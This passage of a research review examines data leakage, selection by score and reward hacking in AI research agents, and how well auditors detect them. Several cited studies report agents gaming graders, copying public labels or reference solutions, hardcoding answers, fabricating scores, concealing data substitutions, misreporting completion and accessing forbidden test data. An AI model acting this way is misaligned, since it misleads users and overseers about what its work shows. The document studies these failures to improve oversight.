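The statistics of picking the best of many scores support this explanation. When all candidates are scored on the same validation cases, their scores are correlated and much of the luck cancels out in the comparison. When each candidate has its own random split, the luck is closer to independent, so the search selects more strongly for easy splits. It then builds its next candidates on the lucky winner, so the error affects those candidates as well as the final choice.

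The hidden evaluation may have removed more than noise, however. It fixed the split, hid the labels and replaced the agents' scoring code all at once. The agents' own evaluations could contain bugs and leaks as well as lucky splits, and a search that rewards high scores may favour all three. The experiment gives good evidence against gradual overfitting to a fixed search set, but it doesn't show how much of the 15 points came from each of the other causes.

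### Smaller effects in a second study

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, an October 2026 study from EPFL and Apple, tested several remedies on 29 *MLE-bench* competitions. The basic setup ran independent sessions of up to six hours within a 12-hour limit, then submitted the entry with the best validation score. The selection gap is the difference in percentile between the submitted entry and the one with the best test score.

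One remedy added strict validation guidelines to the prompt. Another withheld the labels of a fixed validation set. The last had a first session build a simple pipeline with a sound validation split, then started all later sessions from that pipeline.

| Setup | Submitted entry | Best entry by test score | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
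| Strict guidelines | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Hidden validation | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |
| Shared first pipeline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |

The study states that its statistical power is too low for strong conclusions. The intervals for strict guidelines and hidden validation overlap widely with the interval for the basic setup. The shared pipeline reduced the gap most clearly, but mainly because its best entries were worse. None of the remedies clearly improved the entry that the system would submit.

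A selection gap is also an imperfect measure of inflation. The entry with the best test score was picked from many and benefits from luck on the test data, so some gap would remain even with an ideal validation procedure. Sessions with more varied entries will tend to have a larger gap, even if the agent is no less honest.

The researchers suggest that the basic setup suffers because each session designs its own split, which makes the scores hard to compare. In a separate 24-hour test, the gap was only 1.9 points for one continuous session, compared with 6.8 for independent sessions. The hidden-validation result fits this explanation less well, since a fixed split should also have made the scores comparable, but the data are too noisy to reject the explanation.

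The contrast with the 15-point gain in *AIRA2* may come from how the two systems use scores. In *AIRA2*, agents use scores to choose which solutions to develop further, so a misleading score can misdirect hours of work. In the later study's basic setup, the sessions are independent, so a misleading score can harm only the final choice. The studies also used different language models, time limits and hardware. In both, hidden validation leaves fewer records for training and requires somebody to prepare the split.

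Gaps were modest in a third comparison, in which the agents could never see the test data. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per task and 100 experiments per run. On a scale where 1 is the full distance from the worst to the best possible score, the agents' average improvement on test data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. These are absolute differences, which also count test results that beat validation, so they overstate how much the validation results were inflated. Agents with larger gaps didn't get significantly better or worse final results.

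### What a hidden random split inherits

Hiding the labels protects against an agent that trains on them or scores itself wrongly, but not against faults that were in the data before the split. *AIRA2* draws its hidden sets at random from the labelled data, and a random split of the hospital's archive would scatter each patient's X-rays across the training and hidden sets. If a patient has three X-rays and one lands in a hidden set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data. Exact copies cause the same problem, as do neighbouring days in a financial forecast.

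These cases also lack the usual warning sign, a large gap between the score on the set that guides the search and the score on the set used to choose the winner. Both sets are related to the training data in the same way, so both scores are too high by about the same amount. A small gap shows that the agent hasn't overfit the search set, but not that either score would hold for new patients.

The mathematical guarantees have the same weakness, because they assume that the validation cases are independent draws from the population the claim is about. In the earlier example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people, the formula with n = 600 puts a single fixed model's score within 5.5 points of its true value. For a claim about new people, n should be 30, which widens the limit to 25 points. The ladder would not detect that 600 was the wrong n, because it receives only a list of errors.

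Whoever prepares the hidden sets can avoid part of this by removing duplicates first and then holding out whole patients, sites or later periods. These steps don't remove an illegitimate feature such as the chest drain.

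## Whether choosing by reported score favours leaking pipelines

A research agent that tries many pipelines and keeps the highest-scoring one can't tell from the score whether that pipeline predicts well or leaks. If some candidates leak, and leaking raises the score the agent uses to choose, the winner becomes more likely to leak as the agent tries more candidates. The agent doesn't have to intend or notice any leak for this to happen.

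Two other pressures can add to this selection effect. The prompt may include an instruction to get a high score, which gives the agent a reason to look for shortcuts, and the agent's language model may have learned in training that shortcuts earn rewards. Both raise the share of candidate pipelines that leak, and selection by score then favours the leaking ones. Rewording the prompt may stop an agent from looking for shortcuts, but a pipeline that leaks by accident can still be selected for its high score.

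### A model of the selection effect

Suppose the scores of clean candidates follow a bell curve, 5% of all candidates leak, and a leak adds three standard deviations to the score. If the hospital's clean X-ray models have an average AUROC of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the leaking ones average 0.83. For a leaking candidate with score x to win, every other candidate has to score below x. The probability that the winner leaks is therefore

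n·p·∫ φ(x − d)·[(1 − p)·Φ(x) + p·Φ(x − d)]^(n−1) dx,

where n is the number of candidates, p is the share that leak, and d is the advantage from leaking in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the probability that a clean candidate scores below x, and φ is the bell curve itself.

The table gives the results for p = 5%. Its last four columns show how often the winning pipeline leaks, depending on how a leak changes the score.

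| Candidates | Searches with at least one leak | Leak adds 3 SD | Leak adds 1 SD | Leak has no effect | Leak costs 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 16% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 64% | 58% | 20% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 32% | 5% | 0.3% |

When a leak raises a pipeline's reported score by three standard deviations, a leaking pipeline is selected in nearly every search that contains one. When the leak is weaker, a clean pipeline that scored high by chance can be selected instead, so the share of selected pipelines that leak grows more slowly.

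Choosing by reported score therefore favours the leaks that inflate the score most. Based on Sharma's measurements, a pipeline that scales on all rows would be chosen no more often than a clean one. Target encoding on all rows, however, adds 2.4 points, which is a large advantage if clean candidates typically differ by about a point. So even if an agent's programs contain few leaks overall, the one it kept may have a serious leak.

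The model treats candidates as independent, but most research agents build each new version on the best one so far. They keep an edit that introduces a leak and discard a later edit that fixes it, because fixing the leak lowers the score. If each of 30 edits has a 5% chance of introducing a leak, 79% of runs will introduce at least one, and few of those runs will later fix it.

The 5% and the three standard deviations are only assumptions, but experiments show the same effect. Forward selection, which uses no language model and so can't intend anything, picked every leaking feature in all 10 runs by Bao and colleagues. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents to use tools and write code, counted how often agents copied a reference solution that the developers had left within reach. In one early training run, agents copied it in 12.3% of all attempts on a set of coding tasks, but in 42.8%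 of the attempts that earned a reward. Attempts that copied were therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't. The copying was hardly accidental, but a reward based only on the result favours accidental leaks in the same way.

### Scores that a leak can't raise

Choosing by score doesn't favour leaking pipelines if the score comes from data the leak doesn't affect. The chosen pipeline then leaks 5% of the time, however many candidates there are. If relying on the leak also makes a model worse on clean data, choosing by that score favours pipelines that don't leak. In the competition about spaceship passengers, the inputs built from the answer column lowered the agent's test accuracy, so an agent choosing by score on clean validation data would have rejected that version.

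Whether held-out data are really out of an agent's reach depends on the kind of leak. Hiding the validation labels stops an agent from training on them, but a model that relies on chest drains keeps its advantage. Even with clean data, luck can still affect which pipeline is chosen, and in *AIRA2* it was probably a larger problem than overfitting.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that the link between shortcuts and success among coding agents reversed after the researchers removed known leaks from the environment. The agents then solved about 60% of their tasks overall, but only 47% when they tampered with the tests and 52% when they fitted their code to the visible tests. Agents may turn to shortcuts mainly on tasks they can't solve honestly, so these figures don't prove that the shortcuts lowered the success rate. But a developer who kept only the successful runs would no longer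 favour the shortcuts.

### Two AI scientist systems that chose by test score

Luo and colleagues examined how two open-source systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose between their own experiments. They invented a task to rule out memorized answers. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of symbols, each of which has one of four shapes and one of four colours. To be accepted, a sequence must meet every condition in the rule, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red".

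The first experiment tested whether the systems used test data in training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test data or in all the data. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would get the flipped cases wrong, so a system that didn't train on test data should not score above 80% or 70% on the test, except slightly by chance. The researchers gave the systems this ceiling as the best known result but didn't tell them about the flipped labels. Each system did 20 runs.

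Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, with 71% against 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, including three scores of 100%. The researchers found no sign that either system had peeked at the test data. In these runs, the systems had used a subsample of the data or created a synthetic dataset. Agent Laboratory also created a synthetic dataset in a run that stayed below the ceiling. According to its logs, it made both substitutions to speed up training or prototyping, but it disclosed neither in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes failed to disclose its substitutions.

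The ceiling exposes only large leaks. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, hardly better than guessing, so a leak could have added 15 points to any of those scores without pushing it above the ceiling.

The second experiment tested whether test scores affect which candidate experiment the systems select. Both systems use a language model to judge which candidate is best, and the model has access to the test scores. From each of 20 research projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set with the order of the test scores reversed, so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. Each system judged each version ten times. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates from both versions.

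| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores clearly influenced which candidates both systems chose. Some of this influence could be sensible caution, because a good validation score with a poor test score may indicate a bug. But caution doesn't explain why The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score in almost half the trials. Choosing this way uses the test data for validation and favours any candidate whose leak includes that data.

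Other questionable choices had little to do with scores. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 benchmarks, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2, however, seemed to favour easy benchmarks, choosing from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time when it was given the best earlier results and 18% when it wasn't. Given two equally valid measures of accuracy, neither system consistently reported the more favourable one.

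Readers of the finished papers would have struggled to notice any of this. The researchers had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash audit 200 projects for each of four faults, with the fault present in half the projects. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, but the model still flagged 22% of the projects without a leak. The researchers created the leaks by adding the test data to the training data, a crude fault, so accuracy may be lower on subtler leaks.

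The language models in these 2025 experiments are now several generations old. The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini. Newer agents seem to document their work much better. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked nine agents to write a follow-up paper to each of 15 recent studies. Its integrity criteria include whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65% of these criteria, Opus 5.5 met 90% and GPT-6 Astra met 98%. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same 135 papers, only 21 met all the criteria. Eleven of those were by GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. These criteria should expose an undisclosed subsample, but a leaking pipeline can still meet them if the agent documents it accurately.

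### Leaks and shortcuts across hundreds of studies

An October 2026 study tested agents on 220 data science tasks. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a digest page with two AI-written summaries, reports that most solutions had at least one fault, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more elaborate agent software didn't prevent this. Leakage was positively correlated with accuracy, as the selection model requires, so users who rank such solutions by accuracy will tend to pick leaking ones. The summaries don't give the rate of leakage or the strength of the correlation. The correlation also doesn't prove that leaks raised the scores, since it could arise if agents leaked more often on easy tasks.

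In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 100 tasks each, based on published research in seven fields, for a total of 800 runs. In each run, the agent worked alone from the first idea to the finished report. A judging agent then checked the run's logs, code, data and report for 45 types of failure that human experts had defined.

The judge found circular validation or reliance on a shortcut in 69% of the runs. Validation is circular if the test can hardly fail, for example because the agent generated the test data from the assumption it was testing. The 69% is not a leakage rate, because this category is broader than leakage.

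Agents took shortcuts even on the 70 tasks that had no score, so pursuing a score can't be the only cause. On the 30 tasks that had one, some agents fitted their work to the grader. One task was to learn from examples how to solve differential equations. The README file stated the exact solution to one of them, sin(πx), and the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. The formula's error was close to zero. In a task on quantum error correction, the agent had to search for the best configuration. It submitted a program that returned a stored answer and did the real search only if somebody switched on an option, which the grader never did.

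In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical problem when reviewing its own work but left its conclusion unchanged. One agent found that its forecasting model had a 22.4% lower error than a neural network. It noted in its review that the neural network was almost certainly broken, making the comparison "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

The exact percentages are uncertain. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, 85% of the judge's findings were correct, and it found 81% of the failures the experts had marked. But the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the failure types, so the judge may do worse on the rest. The paper gives no separate accuracy for circular validation. Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the language models rather than the software around them, but their experiment can't separate the two because each model ran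 in only one agent program.

### Prompts that ask for a high score

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested how much the prompt matters. They planted leaks in three artificial tasks and asked seven agents to get the best possible score on a public test set:

- Overlapping sources: records from the same user or device are in both the training and test data, so an agent can look up the typical outcome for each source.
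- Near duplicates: each test row has close copies in the training data with the same outcome.
- No signal: the labels are coin flips, so any score above 50% comes from luck or from fitting the public labels.

A hidden test set without the leak showed how much of each score was real. For half the runs, the prompt included a rule warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. Two language models judged whether each run was reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task.

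Reward hacking occurred in 60.2% of the runs without the rule and 54.0% of those with it. The rule helped most with GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%, but made little difference for most other models. The rate was 83% for overlapping sources, 73% for near duplicates and 16% for the task without a signal.

Although the term "reward hacking" suggests intent, the judges also counted runs in which ordinary optimization had led to a model that relied on the leak. The 60.2% can therefore include accidental winners like those in the selection model. Some of these runs are also debatable because, without the rule, the agents weren't told that the model would have to work for new users or devices, and looking up the typical outcome is legitimate for known ones. The 54.0% is stronger evidence of misbehaviour because those agents had been given the rule. In the runs that both judges flagged,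 six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time.

Reward hacking occurred in 71% of runs with 100 rows of data, compared with 48% of runs with 100,000 rows. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a genuine signal is easier to find in more data. Luck also affects scores more in small samples. With 100 rows, the public test set has 20 rows, and the best of 20 models that guess at random would score about 71% on it.

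An insistent user can push agents further. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), the user sees only the public score and asks for a higher one every round. In all ten pilot runs, which used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agent eventually exploited the public score. That score reached 100% each time, while average accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that agents in *Chasing the Public Score* mostly copied the public labels into their predictions or trained on them. GPT-5.4 first did so after 1.4 rounds on average and Opus after 3.6, so Opus often made several honest attempts first.

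Yet pressure doesn't always produce cheating. Prasad and colleagues also ran pilots with autoresearch, a setup in which agents get detailed instructions for improving the training of a small language model and must log every experiment. No agent clearly cheated, even when the researchers set impossible targets and told the agents that a funding demo depended on strong results. But when the researchers removed four rules against cheating from *PostTrainBench*, agents cheated in four of five runs. In another small pilot, an instruction to log experiments seemed to stop the cheating. However, agents in the main experiment also had to keep a log, and most still used the leaks.

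Leakage depends on the model as well as the prompt. Using identical prompts, Bencsik and colleagues found leaking validation in about half of the runs with Sonnet 5.5 and in none with Fable 5.1. The *BAITBENCH* agents used older models, so current models may not respond as weakly to the rule. In LeakBench, GPT-6 Astra followed an explicit rule about prediction time in all ten runs.

### Habits learned in reinforcement training

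In reinforcement training, a language model attempts many tasks, and each update makes the kinds of attempts that earned high rewards more likely. This is also selection by score, but it changes the model itself. If leaking solutions get higher rewards, the model could learn to leak on new tasks too.

Training agents on their scores can reward leakage in machine-learning tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a model on Kaggle competitions from *MLE-bench*, using the grader's score as the reward for each valid solution. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) did much the same on 22 competitions, with rewards based on either the performance measure or the solution's leaderboard rank. Because the grader computes the score, an agent gains nothing by reporting an inflated validation result. But a leak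 that also raises the grader's score would earn a higher reward, and training would reinforce it. Neither study was designed to measure leakage, so they don't show whether the agents learned to produce such leaks.

Evidence that reinforcement can create habits of this kind comes mostly from programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could cheat on the tests, then gave them different programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards, though this training began with a stage of learning from examples. The effect of reinforcement is easier to see in Qwen3-8B, whose rate rose from 3% after the first stage to 17% after reinforcement.

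*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks closer to data analysis and compared two models built on the same base. After the base training, DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly on examples and DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement. V3 exploited shortcuts at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%. On tasks that involved data pipelines, the rates were 0.4% and 12.1%. One of these tasks was to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. R1-Zero read the checking program, found that the program never loaded the submitted model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. This is fabrication rather than leakage, but it also obtained a score without the work. The training of the two models differed in other ways too, so reinforcement may not explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training presumably also included reinforcement, had a rate of 0%.

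Whether training increases cheating seems to depend on what it rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that two models cheated less on one test after ordinary reinforcement training in coding than before it. On a second test, their cheating rates were 0.5% and 6.4% after this training, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded cheating.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, acknowledges that training can reinforce reward hacking and that early experiments showed a tendency towards it. The developers turned those cases into training examples to counter the tendency. They also had an agent look for leaked solutions in the training environments, closed the gaps it found and ran the agent again. None of these experiments measured train-test contamination in prediction studies before and after reinforcement training.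 Such training could plausibly teach agents to leak, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the effects of selection and prompts.

### The same selection among human researchers

People also try several analyses and keep the best. Roy notes that the remedy for preprocessing leakage is well known but people seldom apply it in published code. In the civil-war studies, four of the 12 papers had leaks, and the same four were the only ones to make the striking claim. Leading journals published all four. If leaks were unrelated to such claims, the chance of this exact overlap would be 1 in 495.

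Research on agents can involve similar selection. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* selects by the grader's score when it reports the best of 128 samples from its trained model. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents speed up a familiar human failing, because they can quickly produce plausible analyses from which somebody selects the publishable positive ones.

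Human researchers have some protection against leakage that agents may lack, since they may know how the data arose and a public correction can damage their reputation. Agents have other advantages, since a system can log every candidate they try and someone else can control the scoring data. None of these experiments gave the same tasks to people, so they don't show whether people or agents leak more often per pipeline.

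The number of pipelines tried can matter more than how often each one leaks. Suppose that, in the selection model, a leak raises a pipeline's score by three standard deviations. If a person tries ten pipelines, each with a 5% chance of leaking, the highest-scoring one leaks 37% of the time. If an agent tries 100, each with a 1% chance of leaking, the highest-scoring one leaks 49% of the time.

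## How well agents find leaks in their own work and in that of others

When an agent keeps its highest-scoring pipeline, someone has to check whether a leak produced the score. The checker can be the agent itself, a fresh copy of the same model, a different model, or a person working with an auditor. An auditor is a program or agent that examines a study's code, data, logs or report. Auditors find far more errors when they can open the code and records behind a claim than when they have only the report. Most of the experiments measured how well auditors find coding errors or false statements, and only a few cases involve leakage.

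### Four ways to check a study

| Checker | What it can see | Errors it may share with the author |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same run | everything it did, including abandoned attempts | its assumptions about the data and the task |
| A fresh copy of the same model | the files it receives | gaps in knowledge and habits from training |
| A different model | the files it receives | habits learned from the same public code |
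| A person with an auditor | the files, the auditor's findings, and the person's knowledge of the field | the auditor's oversights, if the person doesn't question them |

The agent that builds the X-ray model may assume that every image shows a different patient and so split the archive at random. If it reviews the split in the same run, it will probably rely on the same assumption. A fresh copy starts without the assumption but may make it again, because both copies have the same training. MLE-STAR's leakage checker has this weakness if the same model writes and checks the code. A different model may not make the same assumption. However, if the archive contains no patient numbers, no model can test the assumption from the files, whereas a radiologist can ask the hospital how it collected the images.

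*Into the Unknown* describes an error that a check in the same run missed. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The model then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of expected experiments from the launch script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs.

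An independent checker can also lack evidence that the agent has. The agent's history shows that it scored 30 models on the same file, but a checker that receives only the final script can't detect this.

### Self-review and independent review of the same errors

Language models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected an error 64.5% less often, on average, when it appeared in their own answer than when it came from outside. This "blind spot" shrank by an average of 89.3% when the researchers made the models continue with a word that usually introduces a correction, so the models could evidently correct many of these errors but rarely did so unprompted. The study used older models and short answers, so its figures may not apply to a current agent reviewing a long project.

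*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether it helps to review work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. Song inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and compared four kinds of review.

| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Same session, two reviews | 21.7% |
| Helper agent that knows the context | 23.8% |
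| Fresh session | 28.6% |

The fresh session did better than a repeated review in the same session, but its small lead over a single review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a clearer advantage, which came from only one of the three runs. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) also describes the difference from a single review as unresolved. All four scores are low, so reviewers in every condition missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or both.

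Asking for another round of review mostly adds false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round increased the real errors found per piece of work from 2.64 to 3.03 and the false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight more false alarms for each additional real error. The paper's explanation is that reviewers find the easy errors first, then produce speculative objections when asked for more.

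False alarms do damage if the author acts on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) let a model revise its answers after a review. Self-review detected the largest share of errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers and didn't significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little harm mainly because the answering model kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that self-review rejected. The model changed the other three, and all three became wrong. In a prediction study, the equivalent harm is removing a legitimate input, as happened with the small model in LeakBench.

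Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, made a similar comparison with scientific code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote programs for single steps of larger research problems. Of these programs, 150 passed and 81 failed numerical tests that scientists had written for each step. Haiku itself and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then audited the programs without seeing the tests. Each auditor read every program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading reported a serious defect. Dong ran the audit once with instructions that opened with the whole research problem and once with instructions that focused on the step.

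| Auditor | Instructions focused on | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | whole problem | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | single step | 73% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | whole problem | 41% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | single step | 26% | 18% |

With the narrower instructions, Terra flagged faulty programs 37 percentage points more often than correct ones, while for Haiku the difference was only 8 points. Haiku may be a worse auditor in general, rather than especially likely to miss its own errors. Dong also ran Haiku with a setting that makes repeated readings nearly identical, so eight readings gave it few extra chances to find a fault. A fairer test would also have Haiku audit programs written by Terra.

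Auditors differ both in whether they notice a defect and in how serious they judge it to be. Dong tested a stronger model from Haiku's vendor on general programming problems, and it reported serious defects in far fewer faulty programs than Terra did. When Dong also counted minor findings, the stronger model flagged 59% of the faulty programs and 34% of the correct ones, while Terra flagged 35% and 19%. An auditor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate and the rule for counting a finding.

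The false-alarm rate matters most when leaks are rare. With a single reading and the narrower instructions, Terra flagged 62% of the faulty scientific programs and 20% of the correct ones. If leaks were as easy to find as these faults, and 10 of an agent's 100 pipelines leaked, Terra would flag about six leaking pipelines and 18 clean ones. Someone would have to rerun all 24 to learn which ones leaked.

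### Reading the report or checking the files

Access to the logs and code has a clearer effect on detection than the choice of reviewer. In the experiment by Luo's group, a language model detected faults with 51% accuracy from the papers alone and 74% with the logs and code.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, 2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. A reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents that could also inspect the code and logs rated the same papers 0.85 points lower. Some of that drop may reflect stricter reviewers, since the agents' scores differed widely. Across all 117 papers, OpenAI's Codex gave an average score of 2.89, while Kimi Code, a Chinese coding agent, gave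 5.69.

The researchers themselves then inspected every paper and its files. The reported results or methods didn't match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. One paper claimed to have used 87 test programs, but its files supported only 20. Another reported numbers that the agent had written into its script in advance. None of the study's fault categories covers leakage, so a paper with leakage could pass this inspection.

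The agents did not consistently favour their own papers when reviewing them. Kimi Code gave its own papers its lowest average score. Codex rated its own papers one point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers rated Claude Code's about half a point higher. That could be bias, but Codex's papers also had the fewest mismatches. The scores agents gave themselves while working were less useful. Kimi Code rated its experiments higher after 91% of its revision rounds, by an average of 2.2 points, yet most of its finished papers contradicted their files.

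*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents checking each other's work on a larger scale. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that posted studies with code and data on a shared server. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected some of their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. These counts don't show how many errors the agents left uncorrected.

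Agents in one laboratory also founded a journal, whose referees read only the text. The referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Although the corrected versions disclosed the limitation, the referees couldn't tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

When refereeing paused, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in each:

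- One checking program looked up the answer key.
- One prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor raised the alarm, a different agent checked a study it had submitted, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the study. Removing the leak lowered the accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant. An agent can therefore find a real leak in its own work, at least after another agent has pointed out similar faults. We can't calculate a detection rate from this episode because nobody knows how many leaks the other submissions contained.

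Running code also helps to sort valid objections from false alarms. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Even with scripts, however, agents can miss the same problems, which Maier attributes to many of them running on the same model families.

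Maier concludes that the agents reliably checked numbers against output files and code against claims. Only checking code against claims can expose a leak. In audits, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested, but this doesn't rule out a leak, because a leaking pipeline's score is as reproducible as a clean one's. The same limit applies to the system in Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, in which a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

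Dong tested a program that traced every reported number to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own files, but none of 25 fabricated results that were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason.

Combining programs and models also helped find faulty data. A program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, a model auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The model auditor also flagged 2.9% of the clean items. LeakBench's provenance check is also a documentation-based program.

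### DiscoveryAgent and its records

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that keeps its records in a form auditors can search. The system tests one hypothesis per round. A director agent sends requests to helper agents that write code, analyse data or search the literature. The system saves every request, the resulting report and the state of the code. Audit agents outside this process can trace a claim to its source, rerun an analysis or return the project to an earlier state. A scientist can question them before choosing the next hypothesis.

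To test the auditors, the researchers took 50 claims from a project in which DiscoveryAgent classified stars of varying brightness. They altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections. An auditor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the structured records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

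An auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and raised one false alarm would score 0.96, and one that flagged all 50 without reading them would score 0.67. The score of 0.268 therefore means the auditor missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report, where a changed number often looks as plausible as the original.

The researchers ran the same test on two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, whose records were less organized. Auditors found fewer of the altered claims there, even after the researchers accounted for the claims' difficulty and type. In one case, the report on Kosmos's work gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The summary they consulted didn't contain the correct figure, only a pointer to another file.

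The most relevant problem the auditors missed was leakage. The coding agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it at the end. The researchers deleted a warning about this from the agent's report, and all three auditors failed to notice the leakage. The evidence was still in the records, but scattered across separate experiments.

A second experiment tested whether audit agents help people. The researchers inserted errors into a paper about an earlier DiscoveryAgent project and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

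| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper describes this as 14 times as many valid errors, but the comparison rests on one inserted error, found by one of the four people without an auditor. A second would have halved the ratio. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the records. Some of the 19 unmatched findings in the audit group may be real flaws that nobody had inserted, rather than false alarms. In one session, the audit agent did raise a false alarm about a number, but withdrew it when the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

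Inserted misstatements are easier to find than flaws the author never noticed. If someone changes 43% to 34% in a report, the correct number is still in the records, and an auditor can find the error by comparing them. If an agent splits an X-ray archive without realizing that some patients appear more than once, its report, code and logs will all agree. The experiment would have counted a claim based on such a leak as correct. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure the detection of errors in research records, not scientific correctness.

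The team did find one leak that nobody had planted. In a project without human guidance, DiscoveryAgent had to predict how mutations change proteins, using ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 experiments. An audit agent examined some saved predictions that DiscoveryAgent was using and traced them to a download of the held-out test data. DiscoveryAgent was instructed not to access these data, and its built-in review agent, which periodically criticizes the work, hadn't prevented the download.

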